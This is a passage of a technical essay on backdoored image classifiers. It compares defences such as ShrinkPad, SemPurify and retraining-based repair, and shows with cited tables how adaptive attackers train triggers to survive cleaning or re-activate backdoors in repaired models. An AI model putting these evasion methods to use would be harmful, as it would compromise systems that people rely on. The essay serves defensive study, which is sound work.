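The image defender's advantage disappears if the attacker guesses the defence. When Li and colleagues proposed ShrinkPad, they also described how an attacker could get round it by randomly flipping, shrinking and moving the triggered images during training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for ordinary backdoors and for backdoors trained this way.

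| Trigger | Flip, ordinary | Flip, prepared | ShrinkPad, ordinary | ShrinkPad, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.8% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |
| Faint square | 0.8% | 100% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Symmetrical pattern | 98.8% | 97.3% | 4.8% | 98.7% |

The attacker didn't need to know how much the defender would shrink a picture or where they would place it, because training on a range of sizes and positions was enough. This also makes random cleaning less useful.

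These results date from 2020, and preparing for one defence doesn't beat them all. The robust patch that beat ShrinkPad in Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests was of this kind, but the four diffusion-based defences stopped it almost completely. They did less well on the larger Imagenette photographs:

| Defence | ASR of the robust patch on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| None | 69.09% |
| ShrinkPad | 85.26% |
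| DataElixir | 46.23% |
| SampDetox | 31.13% |
| BDMAE | 20.54% |
| ZIP | 7.67% |
| SemPurify | 7.33% |

ShrinkPad made this attack more successful. The model must have assigned at least 16% of the triggered pictures to the attacker's class only after the defence had cleaned them. This is probably because the model learned the trigger from shrunken and displaced pictures, and ShrinkPad made the test pictures similar to those. This is the closest published parallel to a web sanitiser that turns harmless input into a working attack, although these pictures already contained the trigger.

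An attacker can also change the trigger after training. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that train the model on a partial or faint trigger and use the full trigger later. The weaker training signal makes the backdoor harder to detect. In a related result, Li and colleagues had found that darkening their square lowered the ASR but brightening it didn't. Mo and colleagues also built an improved detector for such attacks, and more than 90% of the images it flagged were malicious. But it only detects triggered images, so this result doesn't show whether cleaning them would work.

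Whether the attacker or the defender moves first matters even for defences with a proof. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposes a form of randomised smoothing against triggers much smaller than the added noise. The paper stresses that this defence guarantees nothing if the attacker knows the size limit and can exceed it unnoticed.

Physical triggers restrict the attacker more. Someone who can only put a sticker on a sign can't warp the whole photograph or control the camera's distance and angle. When Li and colleagues printed pictures with the trigger and photographed them from near and far, the prepared backdoor worked but the ordinary one didn't. They show only a few photographs, but these suggest that the same preparation can help a trigger survive both ShrinkPad and being photographed.

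Choosing last therefore helps the defender only if the choice is hard to predict. A defender who uses a popular defence with its default settings loses much of that advantage.

### Thirty tries at 3%

A bypass of a web sanitiser exploits a specific mistake. It may work every time on a vulnerable version and stops working once someone installs the right patch. Trigger removal fails on some fraction of triggered images, and there may be no single mistake to correct. A defender can often lower that fraction by damaging the images more, but this makes the model less accurate.

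Suppose a defence fails on 3% of triggered images, roughly SemPurify's average on Imagenette, and an attacker submits 30 of them. If each try is independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

The attacker chooses the trigger, though, so the average isn't the best figure to use. With SemPurify, the attack success rate on Imagenette ranged from 0.28% for blended noise to 7.33% for the robust patch. Over 30 independent tries, an attacker would have an 8% chance of succeeding at least once with blended noise and a 90% chance with the robust patch.

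A defence that fails on a small share of attempts may be better than one with a bug, depending on how easily the attacker can try again. A working web bypass usually succeeds at the first attempt, so a defence that stops 97% of attempts is far better if the attacker gets only one. But if an online service accepts unlimited uploads, the attacker may be able to make 30 attempts in a few seconds, and on average about one of them will succeed.

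The calculation also requires the tries to be independent. An ASR of 3% could mean that every triggered picture has a 3% chance of getting through each time, or that 3% of triggered pictures always get through and the rest never do. If the attacker submits one picture 30 times, the chance of at least one success is 60% in the first case and 3% in the second. Published averages don't distinguish between these cases. Random cleaning makes repeated tries more independent, which helps an attacker who needs only one success.

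Video frames are far from independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 30 nearly identical pictures of a stop sign and its sticker in one second. If a defence misses the sticker in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. TRIM may strengthen this effect, because its cache reuses earlier decisions about similar regions. In later frames, it can skip a sticker it stored as harmless or keep removing one it stored as a trigger.

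This dependence can help or harm the defender. If each of 30 frames in a second has a 3% chance of error, and a door unlocks as soon as one frame matches an authorised face, an attacker would have a 60% chance of getting in within that second if the frames were independent, but only 3% if they were identical. Dependence does harm if a car acts on the label that most of the 30 frames support. The chance of a wrong majority is practically zero when errors are independent, but still 3% when the frames all succeed or fail together.

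### Replacing, retraining or checking the model

No known method separates data from instructions in an image the way a parameterised query does for a database. The closest substitutes act on the model rather than the image.

The most thorough option is to replace the model with a new one trained by someone trustworthy, which contains nothing that the old trainer planted. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a method of removing backdoors useful only if it is more efficient than learning from scratch. But many people use somebody else's model because they can't train their own. The new training data must also be clean, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks on web-scale datasets that needed only about 100 poisoned examples. Even a model trained honestly may still react too strongly to ordinary objects such as tennis balls.

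A less demanding option is to keep the model and train it further on a small set of clean pictures, which may stop it responding to the trigger. The results depend heavily on which pictures are used. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven repair methods with extra data equal to 5% of the training set. Clean pictures that the model had already been trained on preserved its accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor working. Synthetic pictures and photographs from other sources sometimes removed the backdoor more effectively but made the model worse at its ordinary task.

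Repair also gets harder with larger datasets. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, a retraining method called NAD did fairly well on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, but severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, Metasift, runs before training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

A repaired model may still be vulnerable to a modified trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, applied six repair methods to CIFAR-10 models with seven kinds of backdoor, then searched for small changes to each trigger that would make it work again. They ran the same search on models that had never had a backdoor. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

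| Attack | Repaired models | Models that never had a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 17.0% | Not reported |
| Modified trigger, attacker can read the model | 93.9% | 85.0% |
| Modified trigger, attacker can only query the model | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant rather than gone. The CIFAR-10 figures are weak evidence for this, because the search worked nearly as well on clean models, which had no backdoor. Much of its success probably came from ordinary adversarial examples. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the gap between repaired and clean models was much wider (71.0% against 39.8% for an attacker who could read the model), so the repairs probably did leave some of the backdoor behind.

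The attacker who could only query the model could make up to 10,000 queries per image. Adding random noise to every query should make the search harder, and the researchers list this as a limitation of their attack. But in their test on one repaired model, the strongest noise cut clean accuracy to 70% and still left an ASR of 75%. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested a newer repair method on German traffic signs against an attacker with unlimited queries. The modified triggers reached an ASR of at least 50% in half of the cases. The attacker can therefore sometimes act after the defender, by adapting the trigger to the repaired model.

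Someone who can't alter the model can still check its outputs against those of another model that the attacker hasn't tampered with. SemPurify's tagging model could be that second model. It still gave the tag "church" to the picture that the backdoored classifier labelled a dog, so comparing the two outputs would have revealed the conflict.

The second model has to be able to do the same task, however. A general tagging model may recognise a church but be unable to distinguish 43 types of German traffic sign, and a trusted model that could do so might make the suspect one unnecessary. Models without backdoors also disagree with each other. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will give different answers for 18% to 19% of clean images. In practice their mistakes overlap, which reduces false alarms, but two models trained on the same photographs may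 both answer "tennis ball" for the same wrong reason, and the comparison would miss the error.
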